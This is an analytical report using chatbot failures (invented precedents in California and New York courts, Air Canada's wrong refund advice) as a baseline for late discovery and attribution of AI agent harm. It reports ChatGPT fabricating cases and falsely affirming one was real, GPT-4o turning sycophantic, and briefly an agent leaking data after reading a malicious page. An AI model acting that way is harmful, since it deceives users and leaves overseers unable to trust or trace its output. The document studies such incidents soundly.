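# Late-discovered chatbot failures as a baseline for judging AI agent incidents

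## What is being compared, and why agents need a baseline

A chatbot is an AI system that answers in text. Its answers affect the world only when a person reads them and acts on them, for example by filing a document or claiming a refund. An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages and changing files. The two kinds of product are often built on the same models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families that also power the best-known chatbots. Developers released 24 of the 30 agents, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025.

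Researchers have warned that the harm agents cause will be discovered late and will be hard to attribute to anyone. This sets agents apart only if harm from some other technology is discovered sooner and is easier to attribute. Chatbots are the natural comparison, and their failures, including an invented precedent in a California court order and Air Canada's disputed refund advice, are documented well enough to check the claim.

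### The 2023 forecast

The best-known early source is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which 22 researchers wrote for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It forecasts harms from systems that the researchers said had not yet seen widespread public deployment. The nearest existing examples were AutoGPT, a program that chains calls to GPT-4 to carry out a task on the user's computer, and plug-ins that let ChatGPT reach other web services.

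Chan and colleagues decline to say where agency begins. They name four marks instead, and the more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agentic it is:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out the steps.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to reach a particular measurable objective.
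- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or its predictions reach a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, takes notes and edits the text. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, could do some of this work. The user of such a system names a topic and gets back a compiled review, without needing or being able to choose the papers. This matters for late discovery because people might notice a problem at any step they perform themselves.

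Of the four marks, directness most affects when a failure is discovered, because it removes the person who would see an output before it takes effect and could stop it. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often causes harm when its users act on the output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. Long-term planning matters more for attribution. Chan and colleagues point out that analysing one decision probably won't explain a whole series of them, so an investigator who has found the faulty step may still not know why the system took it.

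### Two ends of a scale

All four marks come in degrees, so chatbot and agent are ends of a scale. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give systems rough ratings from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5 with no tools gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. By these ratings, an early agent is one step above a plain chatbot on every dimension except generality, where they are equal.

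These are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their framework preliminary. Their account of environments is more useful here. ChatGPT-3.5 worked in what they call a mediated environment, where it could affect the outside world only when a human interpreted its output and acted on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools worked mainly in that environment but could also act directly, for example by sending requests to other software. Both models are old, and a coding agent of 2026 would presumably rate higher.

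A chatbot with web search is near the chatbot end of the spectrum. Its task is slightly underspecified because it chooses its own queries, and it reads from the outside world, but it writes only to the person who asked. Staufer and colleagues separate such products from browser agents because they mainly retrieve and summarise. Their index requires, among other things, that a system have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools and make at least three tool calls on its own.

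A coding agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool for the terminal, sits well towards the other end of the scale. It changes files and runs commands, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read about it. Its exact position depends on its settings. Staufer and colleagues found that some command-line agents ask the user for confirmation before editing a file or running a command. Each confirmation is a human checkpoint, provided the user reads it. Turning confirmations off moves the same software further towards that end.

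Product names are therefore a poor guide to a system's autonomy. Staufer and colleagues observe that a single chat interface can range from passive question-and-answer, the lowest of five levels of autonomy, to autonomous action on the web, at level four, and that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. Chan had already remarked in a blog post, *Visibility into AI Agents*, that ChatGPT was "no longer a simple question-and-answer chatbot", since it could search the internet and write and run code. Classifying a failure therefore requires establishing the system's level of autonomy when it failed.

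### Delayed harm, and a concession

Section 4.1 of the 2023 paper is the most relevant to time. Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one pervasively embedded in society, and a delayed harm as one whose cause has a non-immediate impact. They argue that even systems that make low-stakes decisions can cause such harms, because actions that each seem inconsequential can together be destructive, long-lasting and hard to fix. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They also discuss recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. If the reward tracks engagement over a long period, the training can favour systems that gradually change what their users want.

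That section offers limited evidence for its argument. The group qualifies the rent example with "might" and reports evidence on both sides for several harms that people attribute to social media. It also acknowledges that many of the harms it lists do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons, which weakens the link to agency.

Earlier, the paper makes a larger concession. It says that automated decision-making, the older practice of letting algorithms decide matters such as public services or court cases without human intervention, "can often exhibit similar kinds of diffuse and long-term harms". The paper then distinguishes agentic systems in two ways. They receive a task without low-level instructions for doing it, and the paper looks ahead to systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods. Both differences concern how the systems work, and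 neither shows that harm from agents surfaces later than harm from the simpler systems. The paper gives reasons to expect more slow and diffuse harm as agency increases, which is a weaker claim than saying such harm is characteristic of agents.

Later writers state the worry more precisely. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the paper behind Chan's post, assessed monitoring and activity logs partly as ways to track the "delayed and diffuse effects of an agent's actions". *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes harms that build up across interactions without crossing any single detectable threshold, and argues that nobody can attribute them without a record of the system's whole trajectory. The claim tested here combines these ideas, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to Chan and colleagues.

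### Late discovery is something else

"Harm that comes late" can mean either delayed harm or late discovery. Delayed harm occurs long after its cause. A smoker may fall ill thirty years after the first cigarette, and nobody could have detected the illness in the first year because it did not yet exist. Late discovery is a long gap between a failure and the moment when someone able to act on it notices. If a shop charges a customer's card twice, the customer loses money that same afternoon but may find out only months later, while going through old statements.

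People often confuse late discovery with delayed harm, but the remedies differ. Logs and alarms can help people discover a harm sooner. They do much less about delayed harm, where the only real remedy is to recognise the cause before its effects arrive. Even the rent example in the 2023 paper arguably belongs as much to late discovery as to delayed harm. If the algorithm did push rents up, tenants paid more from the first month a landlord followed its advice, but it took time for anyone to see the pattern across many landlords. The gradual harms in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* also involve both. They arise slowly, and people are slow to notice them because no single day looks alarming.

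The available cases are much better evidence about late discovery than about delayed harm. Agents built on language models have been in wide use for about two years, which is too short to reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### Why chatbots are the baseline

The baseline is how often late discovery and disputed attribution already occurred with chatbots, and how serious they were. Suppose a researcher found that half of all agent failures took months to come to light. If half of all chatbot failures took just as long, the finding would be about AI products, or perhaps about how little attention organisations pay to software they have bought. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence about agents in particular.

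Risk managers call such a difference marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. European transport regulation uses a similar principle that a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step procedure for applying the idea to openly released AI models, which *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises. The analyst names a threat, asks how large the risk was without the new technology and which defences already existed, and only then looks for evidence that the technology adds risk.

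Some evidence suggests that this baseline is not close to zero. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts 36 verifiable public AI incidents, of which 19 were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Typical detection times ranged from minutes or hours for infrastructure failures, which trigger ordinary error alerts, to months for the slowest class. The sample is small, and the selection favoured incidents with documented harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People can report incidents promptly, so that figure shows gaps in monitoring but not how long detection took. Neither number compares chatbots with agents, but they suggest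 that an agent failure that triggered no alert should not be considered unusual unless chatbot failures are shown to trigger alerts more often.

The choice of baseline can determine the answer, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that AI organisations have no shared one. Agents might compare fairly well with humans. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to automatically record their own activity in detail, which makes their actions easier to read than a person's in some respects. Automated decision systems are another possible baseline, given the concession in the 2023 paper.

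Chatbots have the advantage of sharing more with agents. Many of the same companies build both, using many of the same models, in the same few years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one underlying model can have a very different agentic profile depending on its environment and tools, so comparing chatbots with agents comes fairly close to varying directness while keeping the model fixed. The comparison is still far from an experiment, because the two kinds of system do different jobs for different people, and agents are newer, so their slowest failures have had less time to surface.

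### Four dates and three questions

Comparing cases fairly requires asking the same things of each. Four dates give the timing:

- the failure, when the system produced the wrong output or took the wrong action;
- first notice, when someone able to act on the failure noticed it;
- identification, when someone established which system was involved;
- responsibility, when a ruling, a settlement or an accepted admission settled who must answer for it.

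An invented example shows why a single date is not enough. A chatbot gives a small business the wrong tax deadline on 1 March. The firm's accountant spots the error on 1 June and learns the same day, from a saved conversation, which chatbot made it. The firm and the chatbot's provider then argue until the following January about who pays the penalty. Discovering the error took 92 days, identifying the chatbot took no extra time, and settling responsibility took another seven months. A newspaper might reasonably report that the case took most of a year to resolve, and a reader could take that as evidence of late discovery, even though most of the time was spent on the dispute over the penalty.

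Existing records often obscure these gaps. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), incident records typically carry the date of the report, which can trail the event by days or months. The first date can also be disputed. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. A conversation that goes wrong over several months has no obvious first day, so a range is more accurate than a single date. If nobody has settled who is responsible, the fourth date stays open, and this should be reported as a finding.

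The other half of the claim, attribution, involves three questions, and a case can have a clear answer to one but not to the others.

The user of a chatbot normally knows which system produced a failure, although a third party who receives the text may not know that a chatbot wrote it. With agents, the evidence can be split between the victim and the company hosting the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the company has logs that identify the account but no efficient way to find the relevant session among so many. Its example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but it was traced to OpenAI only when separate investigations at the two companies connected. The paper notes that this gap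 "is not unique to agents", since human attackers create the same difficulty, but argues that the speed and scale of agents make it more urgent.

It can be hard to establish whether an AI system caused a harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, from choices in training and design, to conditions at the time of use, to errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. If an agent leaks private data after reading a malicious web page, the page is one cause and the missing filter on the agent's inputs is another. Testing such explanations requires activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools, much of which public incident databases lack. Chatbot failures can also be hard to explain. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively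 flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the effect. With a chatbot, a person's own decision also comes between the text and the harm.

Responsibility for an AI system's behaviour usually falls to the developer that made the model, the deployer that offers it to others, or, for an agent, the operator that set it to work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004, long before current agents. The argument is that a machine cannot bear legal responsibility, and that neither its developer nor its user can fairly bear it for behaviour they could not predict. Chan and colleagues do not think unpredictability excuses anyone. They argue that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility onto it, and they point to employers, whom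 the law holds liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. On that view, a dispute over an agent's conduct can be long and expensive even if there is no gap in responsibility, and the same is true of a dispute over a chatbot's advice.

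## An invented precedent in a California court order

In a San Diego dispute over a dog, a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist, lasted for most of a year and ended up in the court's own order. Mistakes in court filings ought to surface quickly, since every filing goes to an opponent with a reason to attack it. Courts also already have a rule that the lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents, which makes that lawyer responsible for any false statement of law in it.

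The main record of the dispute is *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, an opinion the California Court of Appeal filed on 5 March 2026. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz had ended their domestic partnership in July 2022, under a judgment that did not mention pets. Two years later, Torres asked the family court for shared custody of a dog named Kyra and for visits. California law leaves such orders to the judge's discretion. Munoz opposed the request, and her cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her without charge.

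### From an article to a signed order

The earliest known source of the invented case, "Marriage of Twigg", is a Reddit article about pet custody battles. Its author, who used the name Sassafras Patterdale and was not a lawyer, called Twigg a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision. It supposedly held that judges deciding custody must consider the emotional well-being and stability of the parties. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz. According to Bonar, Munoz then shared it with her at a family dinner, where someone read it aloud.

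The article gave the citation 34 Cal.3d 926, which refers to page 926 in volume 34 of a series of official reports. The case printed there is *People v. Mozingo*, a 1983 criminal case that has nothing to do with custody or pets. Anyone who looked up the page would have seen within minutes that something was wrong.

Bonar refused the request in a letter to Torres's lawyer, saying she would rely on "established case law". The letter cited Twigg and a second case, "Marriage of Teegarden", which she dated to 1995. A real Teegarden case exists, but it dates from 1986, appears in a different volume and concerns a husband disabled by lupus who wanted spousal support. Bonar also filed an opposition in the family court, attaching a declaration in which her client, Munoz, cited Twigg and asserted that it applied to pet custody. Torres filed a reply that disputed parts of the declaration but did not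 challenge Twigg.

A commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge with both sides' agreement, heard the matter on 19 September 2024. The commissioner ordered no visits and told the lawyer for Torres, the losing side, to write up the formal order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that some trial courts commonly require parties to do this. In the lawyer's draft, "the Court notes" both Twigg and Teegarden and derives from them a duty to weigh the parties' well-being and stability. The commissioner approved the draft as matching the oral ruling.

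It is odd that the draft cited Teegarden, because Munoz's declaration had not mentioned it and the only earlier document known to contain it is Bonar's letter to Torres's lawyer. Someone may have raised it at the hearing, or Torres's lawyer may have taken it from the letter. Nobody transcribed the hearing, and Bonar later told the appeal court that she could not recall whether anyone had argued either case. Either way, Torres's own side wrote two invented precedents into an order against Torres, apparently without looking up either of them.

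### The first challenge

Torres appealed but filed no opening brief, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in August 2025. When he asked the court to reinstate it, Bonar opposed the motion and cited both invented cases again, this time to show that the legal question was not new. The court denied Torres's motion, and nothing in its later account suggests that anyone had yet doubted the citations. Torres's side pointed out that the cases were "invented case law" only when it filed a second motion.

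Discovery took at least 316 days, a little over ten months. The opinion does not date Bonar's letter, Munoz's declaration, the signed order or the second motion, but it does establish that the declaration came before the hearing of 19 September 2024 and that the challenge came after the appeal was dismissed in August 2025. The minimum runs from the hearing to 1 August, the earliest possible dismissal date. The true gap was probably eleven months or more, because Twigg was in the court's file before the hearing and a round of motion, opposition and ruling separated the dismissal from the challenge. How long the signed order stood unchallenged cannot be determined from the opinion, since the commissioner may have signed it weeks or months after the hearing.

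This is a case of late discovery, not delayed harm. If the false precedent hurt Torres, it did so when the commissioner ruled against him. The evidence that it was false was available in law libraries and free databases all along.

At least three people could also have stopped the error before it took effect. Bonar could have looked up the case before citing it, Torres's lawyer had two chances to catch it (the reply and the draft order), and the commissioner had the last one. Twigg got past all of them despite their legal training, so having a person read a chatbot's text first isn't enough to count as a working safeguard.

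### How copying made the case look real

Each new document gave the next reader more reason not to check whether Twigg was real. The case began as a blogger's claim, became "established case law" in a lawyer's letter, and then became part of a court's stated reasoning. Bonar's later excuse to the California Court of Appeal was that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the lower court's official record, but they were there only because her side had supplied them.

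She had made the same circular argument more aggressively when Torres first challenged the case. In her second opposition, she called Twigg "a legitimate California Supreme Court case" and stressed that the trial court had cited it. She also added references to two other series of law reports and a decision date of 5 July 1984, none of which had appeared in any earlier document. These details were false too. Neither reference led to a Twigg case or matched the original reference, and California's courts decided no case of that name on that date. Bonar blamed the wrong year and volume for Teegarden on a typing error and offered the real lupus case in its place. She accused her opponent of failing to do basic legal research.

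The longer citation would have been more convincing than the short one to a reader who trusted her, but it also gave anyone willing to look it up more ways to discover that the case was invented. Throughout, the outcome depended on whether readers treated the citation as evidence or as a claim they still had to check.

### Nobody established where it came from

The Court of Appeal reinstated the appeal and ordered Bonar to produce a copy of Twigg from an official law report. She then admitted that the case did not exist. Her explanation of how it got into the proceedings changed as the justices pressed her. At first she gave her client's declaration and the trial court's order as its source. Munoz supplied the Reddit article in her own declaration. When the court ordered Bonar to explain why it should not penalise her, she described the family dinner and said she had thought she had to defend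 the trial court's order as written.

None of this explained the additional references and the date, which were not in the article, the original declaration or the order. At oral argument, Bonar said she could not remember where they came from. She had no paid subscription to a legal research service at the time and was using other online resources, including AI. She conceded that she may have obtained false information about both cases from AI tools.

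No one named an AI product, and the opinion mentions no saved conversation that could have settled whether a chatbot was involved. The panel described Teegarden as "apparently generated by AI". It traced Twigg to the Reddit article but did not find that AI had written the article. The blogger might have used a chatbot, repeated somebody else's mistake or made the case up. This weakens Torres Campos as a chatbot case, because Twigg has the best-documented history but the least evidence of a chatbot behind it. The opinion is only suggestive evidence about chatbots, though it is strong evidence of how long a false precedent can go unnoticed in a court file.

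It is also unclear whether the citation changed the result. The panel held that a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on fictional cases, and said that these cases "may have influenced the weight" the family court gave to the parties' well-being. But it declined to rule out that the family court could have reached the same result using real law. The family court had also found separately that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited it in the past year. The panel therefore answered only one of the three questions that make up attribution. It left open which system was involved, if any, and whether the false text caused the loss.

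### Forfeiture and the fine

It could do so because a lawyer's duty to verify does not depend on where an error came from. The panel took its standard from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision that requires lawyers to personally read and verify every citation in any paper they file. A lawyer who cites a fictional case therefore commits the same breach whether it was copied from a blogger or a chatbot.

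Torres lost the point because his lawyer had also breached the duty. Appeal courts ordinarily refuse to consider an objection that a party could have raised in the trial court but did not, a rule known as forfeiture. The rule is meant to get mistakes corrected while they are still easy to fix, and to discourage parties from saving an objection in case they lose. Torres had forfeited his objection in two ways, by staying silent about Twigg and by having his own lawyer draft the order that relied on it. The panel could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because doing so would have excused the lawyer's failure to check, and because it was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error.

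So the order stayed in place, and Munoz, whose side had introduced the false cases, kept the result. This arguably gets the incentives backwards, because the public has an interest in court orders that rest on real law, whether or not the two parties were careful. The panel said that reliance on fake cases "erodes public confidence", and it cited *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 Georgia decision in which an appeal court reversed an order because the fake cases it cited made it defective on its face. The California panel protected the public interest by other means. It fined Bonar, published its opinion as a warning, and recommended that the state's judicial authorities consider rules for checking citations, particularly in orders drafted by the parties. This is a defensible division of labour, but the person who discovered the error late still bears the consequences.

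The court fined Bonar $5,000. Recent penalties for fabricated authority in the same appellate district had been $1,500 in one case and $1,750 in another. The panel went higher because she had insisted that Twigg was real, with new false details, after her opponent had exposed it, and because she had still not explained where those details came from. The court also reported her to the State Bar and ordered her to report herself. It did not fine Torres's lawyer.

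As the second reason shows, the panel could not force an answer about the source, but it could penalize Bonar for not giving one. Someone who had kept a record of the conversation with an AI tool and produced it when asked would have been in a better position than Bonar.

### Fourteen days in New York

The best-known case of this kind went much faster. Castel's federal court opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, set out the sequence in unusual detail. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like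 a super search engine".

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his side of the question, then asked for case law in support. It produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. He never had the full text of any of them. Because he was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and checked none of the cases.

The plaintiff's lawyers submitted the filing on 1 March 2023. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ran his own search and could not find several of them either. In April he ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to hand over copies, and they submitted more text from ChatGPT. Schwartz did not acknowledge until 25 May that the cases were bogus and that ChatGPT had generated them. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000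 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named as authors of the fake opinions.

The case took 113 days from filing to penalty. First notice came after 14 days, and the admission that named ChatGPT came 71 days later. The lawyers caused most of that second delay. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply, and he found that both had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had claimed to be on holiday when he asked for more time, but Schwartz was the one going on holiday.

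Once the lawyers stopped resisting, the fabrications could be fully traced to ChatGPT. Schwartz handed over his prompts and ChatGPT's answers, which showed the fabrications appearing one after another as he asked for more cases. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had answered that the case "does indeed exist". That answer could not serve as a check, because it came from the same system that had generated the case.

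The fake cases had begun to spread by copying in this case too. *Varghese* cited other decisions that did not exist, and another invented opinion cited itself as precedent. When Schwartz and his firm hired lawyers to defend them against sanctions, the first version of those lawyers' brief listed three of the fake cases among its authorities. The lawyers promptly caught and corrected the mistake themselves. Castel called it innocent and mentioned it to show how much mischief such citations could do.

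The New York fabrications were detected in fourteen days and the California one in more than ten months, mainly because Avianca's lawyers looked the cases up and Torres's lawyer did not. The New York fabrications were no cruder. They included judges' names, docket numbers and pages of legal argument, whereas Twigg was little more than a name and a number. Avianca's lawyers may have had a stronger motive to check, since Mata's whole answer on the time limit depended on the invented cases. Twigg supported a modest proposition that a family court might plausibly have stated, and readers are probably less inclined to check a claim that doesn't surprise them. This account of motive is a guess, and two cases cannot show how often opponents check citations or how many false ones they miss.

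### A warning that the judge ignored

Noticing a false citation is not always enough to stop it. *H. C. v. Contreras*, decided on 28 May 2026 by a different district of the California Court of Appeal, concerns a mother who asked for a protective order for her son against his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V.", supposedly a 2005 decision, for the meaning of "disturbing the peace". A real case has that name, but it dates from 2004 and concerns a request to change a custody order. The mother's lawyer told the judge that the cited case did not exist and that the brief misstated the statute defining abuse.

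The judge ruled for the father anyway. Her ruling repeated the disputed passage of his brief almost word for word, with "Mother" in place of the mother's first name. It left out the same space after a section symbol, so the appeal court suspected she had copied and pasted the passage.

The appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge. It relied on Torres Campos for the principle that a court abuses its discretion when it rests a decision on fictional cases. Unlike Torres, the mother had objected promptly in the trial court, so nobody could argue that she had forfeited the point. Comparing the two appeals does not isolate the effect of her objection, however, because the reversal in *H. C.* rested on the fictional citation combined with two other errors. The judge had treated a fear of imminent injury as a requirement for every finding of abuse, though the statute makes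 it one of four alternatives, and she had failed to answer a proper request for a written statement of her reasons.

The judge issued her tentative ruling on 18 December 2024, and the reversal came 526 days later. The entire delay was in getting the courts to respond, because the opposing lawyer had found the error before the ruling and told the one person who could act on it. In a case about a child's safety, that is arguably worse than discovering the error late.

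The opinion never mentions AI, and the appeal court made no finding about how Enrique M. came to be in the brief, although an invented case from this period suggests a chatbot. As in Torres Campos, the court decided what the trial court had done wrong without identifying a system. The appeal court ordered no penalty against the father's lawyer, though it quoted the rules that forbid lawyers to mislead a court.

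### Invented citations before language models

Lawyers and litigants could invent precedents without a chatbot. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point to *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, in which a document from the federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation on 2 December 2009, thirteen years before ChatGPT. A fabricated citation is therefore not proof that a chatbot was used, which is one reason not to fill the gaps in the two California opinions by assuming that one was. Liu and colleagues also say that such fabrications used to be rare, so that assumption will now often be correct. It would be reasonable to suspect a language model on seeing Enrique M. or Teegarden, but not to record the suspicion as a finding.

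Their own experiment shows why lawyers still need to look up citations even though models have improved. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if its name did not match the case at the cited location. The Twigg citation would have counted as false. Early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. A lawyer may find it harder to spot an invented minor case than an invented landmark case.

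Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent that searches legal databases and tested it on 1,300 excerpts, many of which contained planted errors. Running on GPT-5, it found 84.4% of the errors, but it scored only 55.0% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, which implies that most of its warnings were wrong. It reliably spotted non-existent cases and mismatched names but found only about half of the wrong page numbers. Such a tool would probably have caught a citation like Twigg, provided that someone ran it and believed the result.

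Courts have mostly responded by restating the duty to check. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a federal court filing already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and since 1993 the duty has continued for as long as the lawyer keeps relying on the filing. Florida's Supreme Court went further in late May 2026, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, and amended the state's rules so that lawyers must verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. That requirement might have made Bonar or Schwartz pause before filing, though both already had a duty to check. It would have done less for the mother in *H. C.*, whose lawyer had checked the citation and told the judge that it was false.

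## The Air Canada chatbot and the disputed refund

Customers have no duty to verify what a company's chatbot tells them, unlike lawyers, who must check what they file. Usually nobody else reads the chatbot's answer before the customer acts on it. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong rule for claiming a refund. The airline admitted within three months that the answer was misleading, but the dispute over whether it had to pay lasted another year.

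The main record of the dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence alone.

### Eighty-nine days, then 371

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

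Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount might be, and an employee put the fare at about $380 each way (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars). The call was probably the best chance to catch the error before it cost anything, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 that day and a ticket home for $845.38 on 16 November.

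Moffatt first asked for the refund on 17 November and kept writing to the airline over the winter. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund. Rivers ruled for Moffatt on 14 February 2024.

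Air Canada admitted the error 89 days after the chatbot gave the advice, and the tribunal ruled 371 days after that, so about four fifths of the 460 days passed after the admission. The airline may have had notice of the error well before day 89, because its employees told Moffatt at some unrecorded point that late applications were not allowed, and anyone handling the request of 17 November could have asked where Moffatt had got the idea. The 371 days include ordinary waiting as well as argument, and the decision does not record when Moffatt filed the claim.

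The dates also cover only one customer's loss. The chatbot may have been giving other passengers the same answer for months before Moffatt asked, in which case the airline took much longer than 89 days to discover the error. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the matter for over a year, but a passenger without a screenshot might have accepted the first refusal.

### Which system, and what it cost

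The screenshot established that the text came from the airline's chatbot. The airline did not dispute this, and Rivers noted that the parties implicitly agreed Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Bonar, the lawyer in the California dog case, provided no such record.

Rivers also accepted that the answer had caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. Their conduct was consistent with this, since they had asked about the discount before booking and then followed the chatbot's instructions. Reliance was fairly easy to establish because it led to two purchases with dates and prices, which is rarely true in disputes over whether a chatbot caused a death.

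The chatbot's answer may not have caused all of Moffatt's loss. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home. The linked page, as Rivers summarised it, excluded requests made after travel was complete, so the return ticket might have qualified for the discount even under the correct rule. Some other condition may have ruled it out, but Rivers did not discuss this. If none did, part of the loss came from how the airline handled the application and would have occurred whatever the chatbot had answered.

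### The "separate legal entity"

The remaining question was whether Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot said. According to Rivers, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. He wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

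The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to, and he does not quote the airline using it. The argument he reports is broader and odder. Read literally, it would mean Air Canada was not responsible for its telephone staff either, and it does not depend on the chatbot having made any decision of its own.

The airline's argument may not have rested on a worked-out legal theory. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Daly (2024) pointed out that parties before this tribunal generally have to appear without lawyers. An employee represented the airline, and it is unclear whether the employee had legal training. In the same exchange, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the airline was borrowing from defamation cases, in which some courts have held that Google is not responsible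 for search results produced without human intervention.

Later writers presented Rivers's description as a quotation from the airline. A BBC report from February 2024 put "separate legal entity" in quotation marks as Air Canada's own words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI liability bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reproduced the passage. Schneier and Sanders (2026) made the same attribution in their opinion article *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the same bill, also titled *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quoted Rivers's whole paragraph, including "in effect".

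The difference matters because the Senate committee cited Air Canada as its example of a defendant trying to blame an AI system's autonomy. If the airline never made that argument, there is even less evidence that companies have tried it.

### Why the airline lost

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that someone else reasonably relies on and loses by. A claimant must prove five elements, and Rivers found all of them:

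- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. It contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- The airline made it negligently, having failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate.
- Moffatt relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so.
- The reliance caused damage, namely the extra cost of the tickets.

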